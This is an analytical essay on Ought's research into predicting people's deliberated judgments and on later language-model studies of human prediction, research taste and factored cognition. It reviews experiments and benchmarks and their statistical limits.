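Someone who always states 90% confidence and picks the right side 80% of the time has a long-run squared error of 0.17. Over five questions, the number the median participant answered, their error is 0.01 with no mistakes, 0.17 with one and 0.33 with two. So about a third of the time they would look almost perfect, and about a quarter of the time they would look worse than someone who always answers 50%. A researcher would need more than 300 answers from each of two such people to tell them apart reliably if their long-run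 errors differed by 0.05.

To separate skill from luck, the team ran a split-half test on the Fermi data. They ranked people by their squared error on a random half of the data, sorted them into groups by rank, and calculated each group's error on the other half. A group's low error should carry over to the other half only if it came from skill. The team repeated this with five random splits and left out people with fewer than six judgments. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally accurate.

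This does not show that people were equally accurate. Some had only about three judgments in each half, so their rank was largely luck. Each group would then mix good and poor judges, which makes the groups look more alike than the people are.

The test also measured how accurate people's judgments were, whereas the algorithms had to predict the judgments themselves. Someone who answers 50% to everything has the same squared error as someone who is right 65% of the time and always states 80% confidence, but a few answers are enough to tell them apart. Two people with equal scores may also know about different subjects. An algorithm could use either of these differences, but the test would not detect them.

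The prediction results fit the team's diagnosis better, because the model with the lowest error on unmasked data, the hierarchical regression, ignores who gave each answer. Evans and colleagues also thought the neural methods did badly partly because people were hard to tell apart. They recommended collecting far more answers per person and reducing noise with practice questions, less ambiguous questions and tasks that hold people's attention.

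### How much did an answer reveal?

For each slow judgment, people chose one of 20 probabilities that a statement was true. Many questions were so easy that people answered 95% to 100%, while others were so hard that they stayed at 50% to 55%. Once an algorithm has learned whether a question is easy or hard, little variation between individuals is left to predict.

Evans and colleagues add that people rarely leaned the wrong way, so that slow judgments of true statements were generally between 60% and 100%, but their results suggest many exceptions. If every answer had been in that range, or between 0% and 40% for false statements, then predicting 80% for true statements and 20% for false ones would never have been off by more than 20 points, which is a squared error of 0.04. Clairvoyant Mean, which makes this kind of prediction with the best available averages, had an error of 0.11. The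 average errors imply that at least 14% of the Fermi answers and 17% of the political ones were outside the range. These figures assume that everyone outside it was completely certain of the wrong answer, so the true shares were probably higher.

The answers varied, but much of the variation came from confident mistakes. If an algorithm predicts 80% and the person's final answer is 100%, the squared error is 0.04, but if the person mistakenly answers 5%, it is 0.56. To do much better, an algorithm would have to predict who will make such a mistake and on which question.

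A single probability gives few clues about the reasoning behind it. On the question about quarters and Canada, Alice might answer 95% because she puts the product at 144 million, while someone else might give the same answer because they put it at 2 million. The website would record 95% for both, although the second person clearly has a wrong idea of the size of Canada or the weight of a quarter and may go wrong on a related question.

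The team therefore suggested asking for richer answers, such as a number, a choice among many categories or a written review, though they warned that these would be harder to model. They also suggested asking questions that are not purely factual. A blogger reviewing a non-fiction book, for example, considers both whether the book gets its facts right and whether they personally learned from it. People's answers would then differ because of their preferences as well as their mistakes.

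### Why didn't the wording help?

Questions differed in difficulty much more clearly than people differed in skill. But for a question nobody has answered, an algorithm has only the wording and any accompanying details to go by. Evans and colleagues said their algorithms could not use this information because each task had fewer than 2,500 questions and because predicting what people will find hard takes knowledge of language and the world.

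The Fermi questions show why this is difficult. Most people can easily say whether a blue whale weighs less than 50 kg, but many will hesitate over 50,000 kg, although the two questions differ only by three zeros. To tell which is harder, an algorithm needs rough estimates of what a whale weighs and what people believe it weighs. The language models the team tried overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of the training questions instead of patterns that hold for new ones.

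The obvious remedy was a dataset with millions of questions and mostly fast judgments, to save time. One 15-second judgment on each of a million Fermi questions would take about 4,200 hours, compared with 71,000 hours for complete sets of three judgments. The team was unsure how well this would work for predicting slow judgments. Ought also published the script that generates Fermi questions and suggested that extra questions, even without human answers, could help an algorithm process the language. Alternatively, researchers could choose a task for which existing language models were useful, such as one related to judging whether a text is positive or negative.

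### Could people do it by hand?

When Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath predicted slow judgments by hand, they did about as well as a simple predictive model. Ought took this as some evidence that the data contained no interesting patterns that people could easily detect but algorithms could not.

That conclusion is reasonable, and it supports the view that the data was the problem. If two researchers who knew the project well saw nothing that the algorithms had missed, a slightly better algorithm of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

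But it is weak evidence, because Ought gives neither their scores nor the number of predictions they made. On Politifact, the best algorithm beat always guessing 50% by only 0.014. If two predictors' squared errors typically differ by 0.1 on a single case, the comparison has a standard error of about 0.01 even with 100 predictions. A result "comparable" to a simple model's could then be almost as good as the best algorithm's or no better than always guessing 50%.

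The check also provides little evidence about patterns that are hard for people to see. Collaborative filtering looks for weak similarities spread over thousands of answers, which nobody can find by reading a table. Carey and McGrath worked from the judgments in the training data, and Ought does not say whether they also studied the questions. Someone who researched each statement and considered how it might mislead people could have done better.

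### Can language models now answer the questions?

There appear to be no published results for a modern language model on Ought's dataset, so the evidence comes from similar tasks. It concerns two abilities, knowing the right answer and knowing what a particular person will conclude. The results for Clairvoyant Mean showed that knowing the right answer would not have been enough on its own.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 Fermi problems. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12% to 34% of problems, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

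Asking the same model many times hardly helped. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. But a model tends to make the same mistake each time it answers a given question. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let the copies debate, their answers converged, but the shared mistake remained.

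These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and they ran with their reasoning modes off. Ought's task also allows larger errors, because an estimate only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. On the question about quarters and Canada, even an estimate more than twice the true value gives the right answer. A leading model that knows the relevant figures and can multiply them should get nearly all such questions right.

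Knowing how far to trust an estimate is a separate problem. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models for ranges that would contain the answer to a Fermi question with a stated probability. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, and 64% when it was 99%.

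Epstein and colleagues fixed this with a method called conformal prediction. On a set of questions with known answers, they measured how far the correct answer fell outside each range. They then widened the range for each new question by the amount that would have covered 99% of those cases. The widened ranges contained the correct answer about as often as they should.

The same method could have given Ought's algorithms reliable ranges for slow judgments, which would have partly met the aim of algorithms that "know what they know". But the ranges would have been wide, because a typical Politifact prediction was off by 35 points. The basic method also adds the same amount to every range, so the algorithms would still have had to learn which cases they could predict well.

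People may still have an advantage in calibration. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held live contests between people and language models, using questions whose clues gradually became easier. The people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

### Can they judge the political statements?

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. For each claim, a model had to give one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that it lacked the information. The score, macro F1, combines how often a model is right when it gives a rating with how many of the claims with that rating it finds. All ratings count equally, and a perfect score is 1.

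Without search, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Where reasoning models did better, they improved by only 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a source.

Much of GPT-4o's gain probably came from finding PolitiFact's verdict instead of working out its own. With search, 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was checking. When DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90. But the summaries included the verdicts, so this result shows that the models could match a claim to a published rating, not that they could have done the fact-checker's work.

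Ought's version of the task was easier because it had two possible answers instead of six. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when the ratings were merged into true and false. That early language model was already about as accurate as the workers in Ought's pilot, who reached 65% on different claims with up to nine minutes of research. Current models should do much better, partly because PolitiFact's verdicts on Ought's statements have been online since 2018 or earlier. A high score on these statements would therefore not show that a model can check new ones.

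### Do they know what people find hard?

A model can know the answer to a question without knowing that most people get it wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well more than 20 models could estimate the difficulty of test questions for students, in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. Larger models were not reliably better. The models tended to agree with one another rather than with the human results, and being good at answering the questions often made their estimates worse. Telling a model to act like a student of a certain ability did not solve the problem.

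*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports something similar for a large reading and writing test. Without any training on the task, GPT-4.1 scored 0.578 for agreement with the real difficulty levels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model, scored 0.625. More capable models treated most questions as easy.

Evans and colleagues would have needed millions of examples to train a model to interpret the wording of the questions. A language model can already interpret the wording. It still has to learn from people's answers which questions mislead them, and Ought's 2,379 Fermi questions may now be enough to make a start.

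### Can they predict a particular person?

Several groups have tried to build "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a specific person would. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, knowledge, preferences and choices, which took each person an average of 2.4 hours to answer. They then gave a language model most of a person's answers and asked it to predict the rest.

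They measured accuracy as one minus the difference between the predicted and actual answers, as a fraction of the range of possible answers. The twins scored 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing. When the people answered the same questions again at least two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins therefore closed a little over half the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

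Ought did not ask anyone the same question again on a later day. If someone would say 95% today and 70% next month, no algorithm can reliably predict the 95%. Without repeated answers, nobody can say how much of the remaining error in the main study came from this inconsistency and how much a better algorithm could have removed.

A question used by Toubia and colleagues shows that a model can know the correct answer and still fail to predict a person's answer. People estimated how many African countries are in the United Nations after considering a high or low number, and that number influenced their estimates. But 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, whichever number they saw, so they didn't reproduce the mistake the experiment was about. On Ought's questions, such a twin would behave much like Clairvoyant, which scored worse than always guessing 50%.

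Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the twins on a harder task in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article, and varied how much information about each person they gave the model, GPT-4.1. The correlation in the table measures how well the predictions distinguish between people on the same question, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly.

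| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the accuracy came from general patterns in how people answer. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts did not improve it significantly, although it did help the model tell people apart. The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they tended to answer perfectly when a question had a correct answer. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall.

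This suggests that collecting more answers per person might not have helped Ought much. The twins had about a hundred times as many answers as the median participant gave Ought, but these improved their predictions little. However, the new studies were often about quite different subjects from the original questions. Ought would have used a person's answers to Fermi questions to predict their answers to other Fermi questions, which should be easier.

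Ought's practical aim was to save expensive human judgments. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that tests of digital twins mostly do not establish how much human measurement the twins could replace. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for at most 4% of the variance in people's answers. By the cost formula from the previous section, even free predictions would then reduce the cost of estimating an average by no more than about 4%.

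### Does it help to train on people's answers?

The digital twins mostly relied on general-purpose models that were given information about a person in their instructions. Training a model on human choices works better, at least when the new task resembles those it was trained on. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on choices from 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants, and tested it on participants whose data had been held back from training.

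Centaur's average score corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur could see each person's earlier choices in the same experiment, but this comparison does not show how much it gained from knowing the individual. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1.

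*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's predictions about a person depended on having that person's own history. The study followed about 600 people across several decision tasks and trained a model to predict how someone would act in one task from their behaviour in another. It then replaced the person's history with someone else's. On tasks that involved risk or delay, the prediction error rose from 0.790 to 0.858, so the model had learned something about individuals. It had learned very little about them on tasks that involved learning categories or estimating values, which are closer to Ought's, where the error rose only from 0.780 to 0.786.

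The same swap would be a useful test on Ought's data. If an algorithm predicts Alice's slow judgments just as well when given Bob's answers instead of hers, it has learned nothing about Alice. Unlike the split-half test, the swap would detect any difference between people that helps with prediction, not just differences in accuracy.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared Chiron, a model trained on people's answers, with some of the leading general models of late 2026. Each model received part of a person's record and had to predict withheld answers or traits in 29 areas, mostly personality and attitude surveys. Chiron got 50.4% right on average, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got between 39.3% and 41.8%. The open model on which Chiron was built scored 38.2% before the extra training. The leading models'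 greater knowledge therefore added at most four points to the open model's score, while training on people's answers added twelve.

Chiron's advantage shrank on four questionnaires that Ye and colleagues had left out of the prediction training. It got 39.1% right, and the other models got between 31.2% and 37.0%. So a model for Ought's purpose would probably still need many people's slow judgments on questions of the same kind.

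## What became of the task of rating machine-learning papers?

The main study had a third task, in which machine-learning researchers could choose to rate papers in their own field. The team offered it on ThinkAgain, the website where volunteers answered the Fermi and Politifact questions, but Evans and colleagues say that too few people took part to give them enough data. The technical report mentions the task only in a footnote and gives no results, time budgets or number of participants for it. FHI's announcement of the report does not mention the task.

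The team probably added the task after the pilot. In his December 2017 talk, Evans described only the Fermi and Politifact datasets. His future directions included a task in which people would judge which of two things is better, so that their answers would depend on their preferences.

Researchers on ThinkAgain were asked, "How useful is this paper for your research?" Evans and colleagues contrast this with asking whether a conference should accept the paper, which they consider the objective version. Conference reviewers are supposed to apply a common standard, even if they often disagree about how, whereas usefulness depends on the reader. A paper about training image classifiers faster could deserve a prize and still be of no use to someone who studies game theory.

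### A preference instead of a fact

Of the three tasks, rating papers was the closest to the project's purpose. Ought told ThinkAgain's visitors that the goal was to help build systems that predict what people prefer after deliberation. The Fermi and Politifact questions have right answers, so an algorithm could partly predict people's judgments by working out the truth. That method doesn't work for a paper's usefulness to Alice, which depends only on what Alice will think.

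Suppose Alice reads the abstract of a paper on a method that is supposed to halve the training time of a neural network. After 30 seconds, she puts the chance that the paper will be useful to her at 70%. An hour later, she has found that the method was tested only on networks much smaller than hers, and she lowers her estimate to 20%. Bob, who works on the theory behind such methods, also starts at 70%, but he finds a proof in the appendix that he can build on and ends at 95%. Neither has made a mistake, and an algorithm should predict 20% for Alice and 95% for Bob.

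Ought gave a similar reason why readers would differ: some prefer detailed mathematical proofs and others prefer explanations in words. Such tastes should carry over from one paper to the next, so a handful of ratings might be enough to show that Alice cares about experiments and Bob about proofs, a pattern collaborative filtering can use. On the Fermi task, by contrast, the team could hardly tell skill from luck. Ought considered the paper-rating task plausibly AI-complete because the algorithm would also have to understand the technical content of a new paper that nobody had rated.

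Further reading should also change more verdicts than it did on the other tasks. Fast and slow judgments in the main study were too similar, and Evans and colleagues recommended that a future task require more thought and research. They also wanted it to be incremental, so that a little more work gives a slightly better answer, because people are reluctant to make an effort that is unlikely to help. Reading a paper fits this well, since a reader can stop after the title, the abstract, the figures or the appendix and usually knows a bit more at each point. The first impression also comes from an abstract written to make the paper look good, so it probably errs in a consistent direction that an algorithm could learn.

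However, because papers have no right rating, the team could not have checked whether people judged them better with more time, as it could on the other tasks. It could only have seen that Alice changed her mind. She might have done so for a bad reason, such as being tired or not wanting to have wasted an hour on a useless paper. One partial check would be to ask her a year later whether she had used the paper. The team also couldn't have used the two Clairvoyant models, which require the right answers.

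### Why was it so hard to find people?

Only someone who does research in machine learning can say whether a paper helps their research, whereas almost anyone can guess the weight of a blue whale. The team therefore had far fewer people to draw on, and it needed more of their time. If a careful reading takes an hour, collecting as many slow judgments as the Politifact task produced, about 2,660, would take more than a year of full-time expert work. ThinkAgain may have given people much less than an hour per paper, but then the "slow" judgments would have been little more than another quick impression.

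Volunteers also got less in return. They could not get feedback on their accuracy or calibration, because there were no correct answers. Ought instead promised researchers recommendations of papers they might like. But good recommendations depend on an algorithm that can predict what researchers like, and the team was collecting the ratings to build one, so the first volunteers had the least to gain.

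Paying people for good answers would also have been hard, because the pilot's bonus scheme only works when there are correct answers. The team could have scored a researcher's first answer against their final one, but then the easiest way to earn the bonus would have been never to change their mind. However, participants couldn't have cheated by looking up the answers, because the questions were about their own preferences.

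Despite the poor turnout, Evans and colleagues thought that some variant of the task would be worth doing.

### The TASTE benchmark

Eight years later, Baig, Joren and Benton collected similar data for *TASTE* (2026), a test of whether language models can identify which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. They solved the staffing problem by paying professional rates to ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

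The researchers judged 135 proposals that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 questions, three for each question. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals (about six minutes each) and another 60 minutes to discuss them (about four minutes each). The work took about 90 hours of the researchers' time in total and produced 540 scores before discussion and 540 after. Each researcher scored 54 proposals on average, whereas the median volunteer on ThinkAgain answered five questions per task.

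For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores after the discussion. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. To estimate human performance, they compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. Those researchers' scores agreed with the answers 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did no better than would be expected by chance.

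Even Fable 5's 60% could be luck. If 19 models had firm preferences that were unrelated to the researchers' or to one another's, the best of them would still be expected to agree with the researchers on about 60% of 92 pairs. There is some evidence that Fable 5 had real ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Longer reasoning also raised its score from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, though on the same pairs. But the models in the test released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5, scored within the range of chance.

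The models scored poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though the instructions told judges not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so this amounts to about three more correct answers. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 points.

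### When experts disagree

The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected because at least one researcher saw a clear difference. Without this selection, researchers comparing proposals written for the same question agreed with researchers outside their discussion pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards; chance would give 50%. More deliberation therefore did not bring the experts as a whole closer to agreement. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgments that people felt strongly confident about after discussion.

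Baig and colleagues went through transcripts of the discussions to find out why people disagreed:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work elsewhere | 23% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| One of them had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One of them did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
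| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

A careful second reading could settle some of these disagreements, such as those due to misreading. Others, especially those due to different expectations and priorities, could remain however much people read. Lasting disagreement is a problem for a benchmark with one correct answer per pair, and Baig and colleagues designed their filters to keep pairs on which people agree. Ought wanted to predict what Alice in particular would conclude, so for its purpose lasting disagreement would have been the most interesting part of the data.

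The same goes for a shortcut the models took when Baig and colleagues showed them examples of earlier judgments. The models often checked which techniques particular researchers liked. Those preferences are good evidence if the task is to predict a particular researcher's opinion, though Baig and colleagues rightly regarded the shortcut as a flawed way to judge a proposal.

The researchers' final scores may also not have been carefully considered. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* asked about web search and doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Ten minutes per proposal is only slightly more than the eight minutes Ought allowed for a political statement.

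### Reviewers' scores and experimental results

Peer review is a much larger source of expert verdicts. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to build SoundnessBench, which tests whether language models can tell if the method in a research proposal is sound before anyone spends time and computing power on it. The benchmark has 1,099 real proposals, labeled using reviewers' opinions. For 327 of them, they also asked experts to judge only the proposal.

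This comes close to having a fast and a slow judgment of the same work, if the reviewers had the finished paper and the experts had only the plan. But different people made the two judgments. If an expert likes a proposal and a reviewer does not like the paper, the reason may be something the reviewer found in the paper or a difference in their standards. Ought avoided this problem by asking the same person twice. Soundness is also closer to the question of acceptance that Evans and colleagues had decided against, and a reader can find a paper sound without having any use for it.

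*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, an ongoing project, compares models' ratings of finished papers with those of human experts for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. Experts rate each paper in several categories, which gives an algorithm more to learn from than a single verdict would. One motive is the cost of expert time, which also made Ought's task hard to staff. According to the project's website, machine reviewing could free resources worth perhaps $1.5 billion a year in the United States alone. However, the experts give their ratings after a careful reading, so the ratings don't show what they thought after the first page.

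Other tests of research taste don't use experts' opinions. Baig and colleagues note that some use citation counts and others use the results of the experiments that an idea leads to. A model that can predict which experiment will succeed could save researchers a lot of wasted work, but it could not necessarily predict which paper a particular researcher will find useful.

None of these projects tested Ought's question of how well a reader's first impression predicts the same reader's later opinion. The data behind *TASTE* could be used for a small test, because each researcher scored the same proposals before and after discussion. Baig and colleagues did not ask models to predict the second score from the first, but they offer the data to AI safety researchers on request. An algorithm would have to predict the second score better than assuming that people keep their first one. It should probably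 also use the discussion partner's first score, since a change of mind may come more from the conversation than from further thought.

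## Why did Ought stop, and why did it turn to factored cognition?

In its update of 16 July 2018, Ought wrote that the team had "invested a large amount of labor for relatively little scientific gain". Human judgments were scarce, but the project's greater demand on Ought was staff time. Stuhlmüller alone had spent about 400 hours on it while also running a young organisation. That was at least half as long as all the volunteers in the main study together spent on their judgments, which would have taken about 790 hours if they had used their full time budgets, though they were free to answer sooner.

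Ryan Carey surveyed the other team members about what had gone wrong, and Ought announced two changes for its next academic collaboration. It would explain a project's goals to new collaborators in more depth, including how the project fitted into Ought's larger plans. It would also consider every month whether to continue, redirect or cancel the project.

About seven such reviews would have taken place between Evans's talk in December 2017 and the technical report. The pilot had already given the team a reason for doubt, since squared error on Politifact tended to rise with more time. But accuracy on Fermi had risen by 20 points, and the team could reasonably have decided to go on after a review in early 2018. The main study's poor results are much clearer in hindsight.

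### The problem with stand-in tasks

Ought still considered the machine-learning problem important, but decided to wait until it could work on the problem with data from its factored cognition project, in which people answer a hard question by splitting it into small pieces. Ought had always intended the prediction of slow judgments to help automate the work in that project. Fermi questions and political statements were only stand-ins for that work, and Ought saw a risk that what it learned from them would not carry over.

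This reason would have applied even if the models had done well. For example, the best algorithm on Fermi used other people's answers to the same questions to learn which ones mislead people. That method can't help with a small step of reasoning that nobody has seen before. Ought could have raised the same objection in 2017, but by July 2018 it also knew how much work a stand-in dataset took. A better one would have needed more people, more answers from each person and more questions. If Ought was going to do that much work, it made sense to collect data in the setting it cared about.

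Ought was already working on factored cognition by then, so it was closing one of two projects. It had published a review of the technical background to factored cognition in March 2018 and had since built two prototypes: Mosaic, a web app for splitting questions into sub-questions, and Patchwork, a command-line program for working out the underlying design. Open Philanthropy had described Ought's early plans as conceptual research and prototypes for "decomposing and automating deliberation". It gave Stuhlmüller's readiness to adjust his plans as one reason for its grant.

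Ought kept factored cognition because it mattered more to its goals, not because it had produced better results. By July 2018, Ought had tested it only in informal trials with one user at a time. Ought admitted that it should have run simple experiments with several people by then, and that it would have to rewrite large parts of Mosaic.

### A question in small pieces

Take the Fermi question about quarters and Canada. On ThinkAgain, one person had to work out everything alone. In factored cognition, the first person sees the whole question but passes most of the work on as sub-questions:

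- How many pounds does $600 in quarters weigh?
- What is the area of Canada in square miles?
- Is the first answer times the second less than 328,000,000?

A second person sees only the question about the coins, and asks how many quarters make $600 and what one quarter weighs. Other people answer 2,400 and a quarter of an ounce, and the second person reports 37.5 pounds. Someone else estimates the area of Canada at 3.6 million square miles, without knowing why it is needed. The person with the last sub-question multiplies the two numbers, gets 135 million and answers yes. The questions and answers form a tree, with the original question at its root.

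Such a tree contains much more information than a single probability. For example, if someone badly underestimates the area of Canada, anyone reading the tree can see the wrong figure.

A program can take over some of the pieces by reusing old answers. Once someone has said how many quarters make $600, nobody needs to answer that again. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested how far this can go with the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation. According to Ought, after he answered questions about two short expressions, the program could evaluate all others by reusing his steps. A stored answer about quarters doesn't help estimate the area of Canada, but reuse works in the lambda calculus because the language has exact rules.

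For a new question without such rules, a model has to predict what a person would answer, and the work on predicting judgments was supposed to help with this. The pieces are easier to judge than Romney's budgets, but mistakes do more damage because each answer feeds into others. If the final answer depends on all 40 pieces of a tree, and a model gets each piece right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 40 right only 13% of the time. The model therefore needs to identify the pieces it is likely to get wrong and leave those to people. Evans and colleagues had wanted models with this same ability to "know what they know".

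A model could also learn to predict the whole tree's answer in one step, as in distillation. The tree's answer would then replace the slow judgment.

### The first experiments

In the last two months of 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic. Each had seven to ten participants, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university entrance exam.

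Ought reported that a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or roughly twelve times as long. Participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought doesn't say whether the one to two hours are elapsed time or everyone's working time added together. If they are elapsed time, the true overhead was several times larger, because several people were working at once.

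Ought thought its participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It was reluctant to draw conclusions about factored cognition in general, but called it "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The participants were also far from typical, since most were AI researchers. If this group needed over an hour for a school exam question, collecting thousands of such answers from the public would be very expensive.

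In most sessions, people had 90 seconds for each piece. Ought found that this made them frantic, and came to prefer limiting how much text a person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. On ThinkAgain, time limits had been the simplest way to separate fast judgments from slow ones. Factored cognition mainly needed to limit what each person knew, and time limits did that poorly.

To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", participants who had the full background and could answer a sub-question directly. They answered the ones that Ought was already confident people could split up. This let participants finish a tree of sub-questions sooner, but a finished tree no longer showed that people without the full background could have done all the work.

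A second set of trials, called Relay, dropped the tree. From September to November 2018, participants took turns on programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, and participants made 281 attempts on 40 problems, solving four of them. Each problem got an average of seven attempts, or about 70 minutes of work, and people needed much of that time just to catch up.

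*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a later account on the forum LessWrong, concluded that relays could solve some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled in the comments that they sometimes had to start by reading a ten-page document, which could take their full ten minutes. They made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that they could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

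Ben Goldhaber, who led the trials, thought they had done little to answer the larger scientific question. The groups found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the people or the software. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. If Ought had given the same puzzles to similar people working alone for 70 minutes, it could have measured how much of the failure came from dividing up the work.

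### Checking the work of experts

In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up a task to splitting up the evaluation of someone else's answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If experts can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild their abilities from small pieces. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up interesting tasks had also produced extremely large trees of subtasks.

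The remaining reason is that a model learning from demonstrations can rarely copy them exactly, so its developers need some measure of which deviations are worse than others. A judge can provide that measure by picking the better of two answers.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide, for example, what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read no more than 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts who had read it each proposed an answer, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing. The experts again gave two rival answers to each question, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. The experts could lie about everything except what the text said and where it said it.

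By October 2019, Ought had solved the problem of finding participants. It reported that more than 60 people were working over 150 hours a week in total. One week of this work exceeded the roughly 100 hours of experiments in the second half of 2018, and six weeks would exceed the most that the volunteers on ThinkAgain could have contributed to the main study. Many participants also stayed long enough to gain experience, unlike most of the ThinkAgain volunteers.

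Answering a question still took a lot of work. One tree ran for more than two months and grew to 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, but never answered the original question. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. Ought also found that even skilled and well-trained participants made mistakes, so it planned to give each piece to several people and let them vote. Voting reduces errors but multiplies the work again.

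By then Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that participants trying to win would develop good strategies for questioning the experts, but many of their tactics suited only these rules and reviews. Ought decided to develop strategies itself and test them on smaller trees.

### Forty-nine arguments about films

Evans, Stuhlmüller and others described the last of these experiments in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, and was at least 90% sure whether the claim was true. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from smaller claims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was, given the evidence. At least four people judged each step.

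A claim counted as true only if every step passed. A step passed if a chosen percentile of the judges' answers, such as the median, was above a threshold. The table shows how much the results for the 49 larger arguments depended on the choice of percentile and threshold.

| Point in the range of judges' answers | Threshold | Accuracy | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
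|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest answer) | 23% | 69% | 91% | 42% |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 67% | 90% | 38% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 59% | 60% | 50% |
| Median | 75% | 55% | 60% | 25% |

Calling every claim false would have been right 51% of the time. The best rule reached 69%, but Ought chose it after seeing the data, so it would probably do worse on new arguments. Under this rule, one judge who rates a step well below 23% is usually enough to reject the whole claim. The judges did contribute something, since people who saw only the claim, without any argument, did no better than chance.

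The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and most steps had an average judgment above 50% even when the claim was false. Some of the disagreement may have come from unclear instructions, and Ought suggested starting again with simpler material, such as arguments about arithmetic.

Noisy participants were therefore still a problem, although Ought could now see the noise much better. Each political statement in the main study had 1.5 judges on average, too few to show whether an odd answer came from the person or the question, while each step in the larger arguments had 7.5. But those arguments required 1,552 judgments, or about 32 per claim, in addition to the experts' work, whereas a slow judgment on ThinkAgain took at most eight minutes of one volunteer's time. A model trained on the verdicts of such argument trees would have had even fewer examples than Evans and colleagues had.

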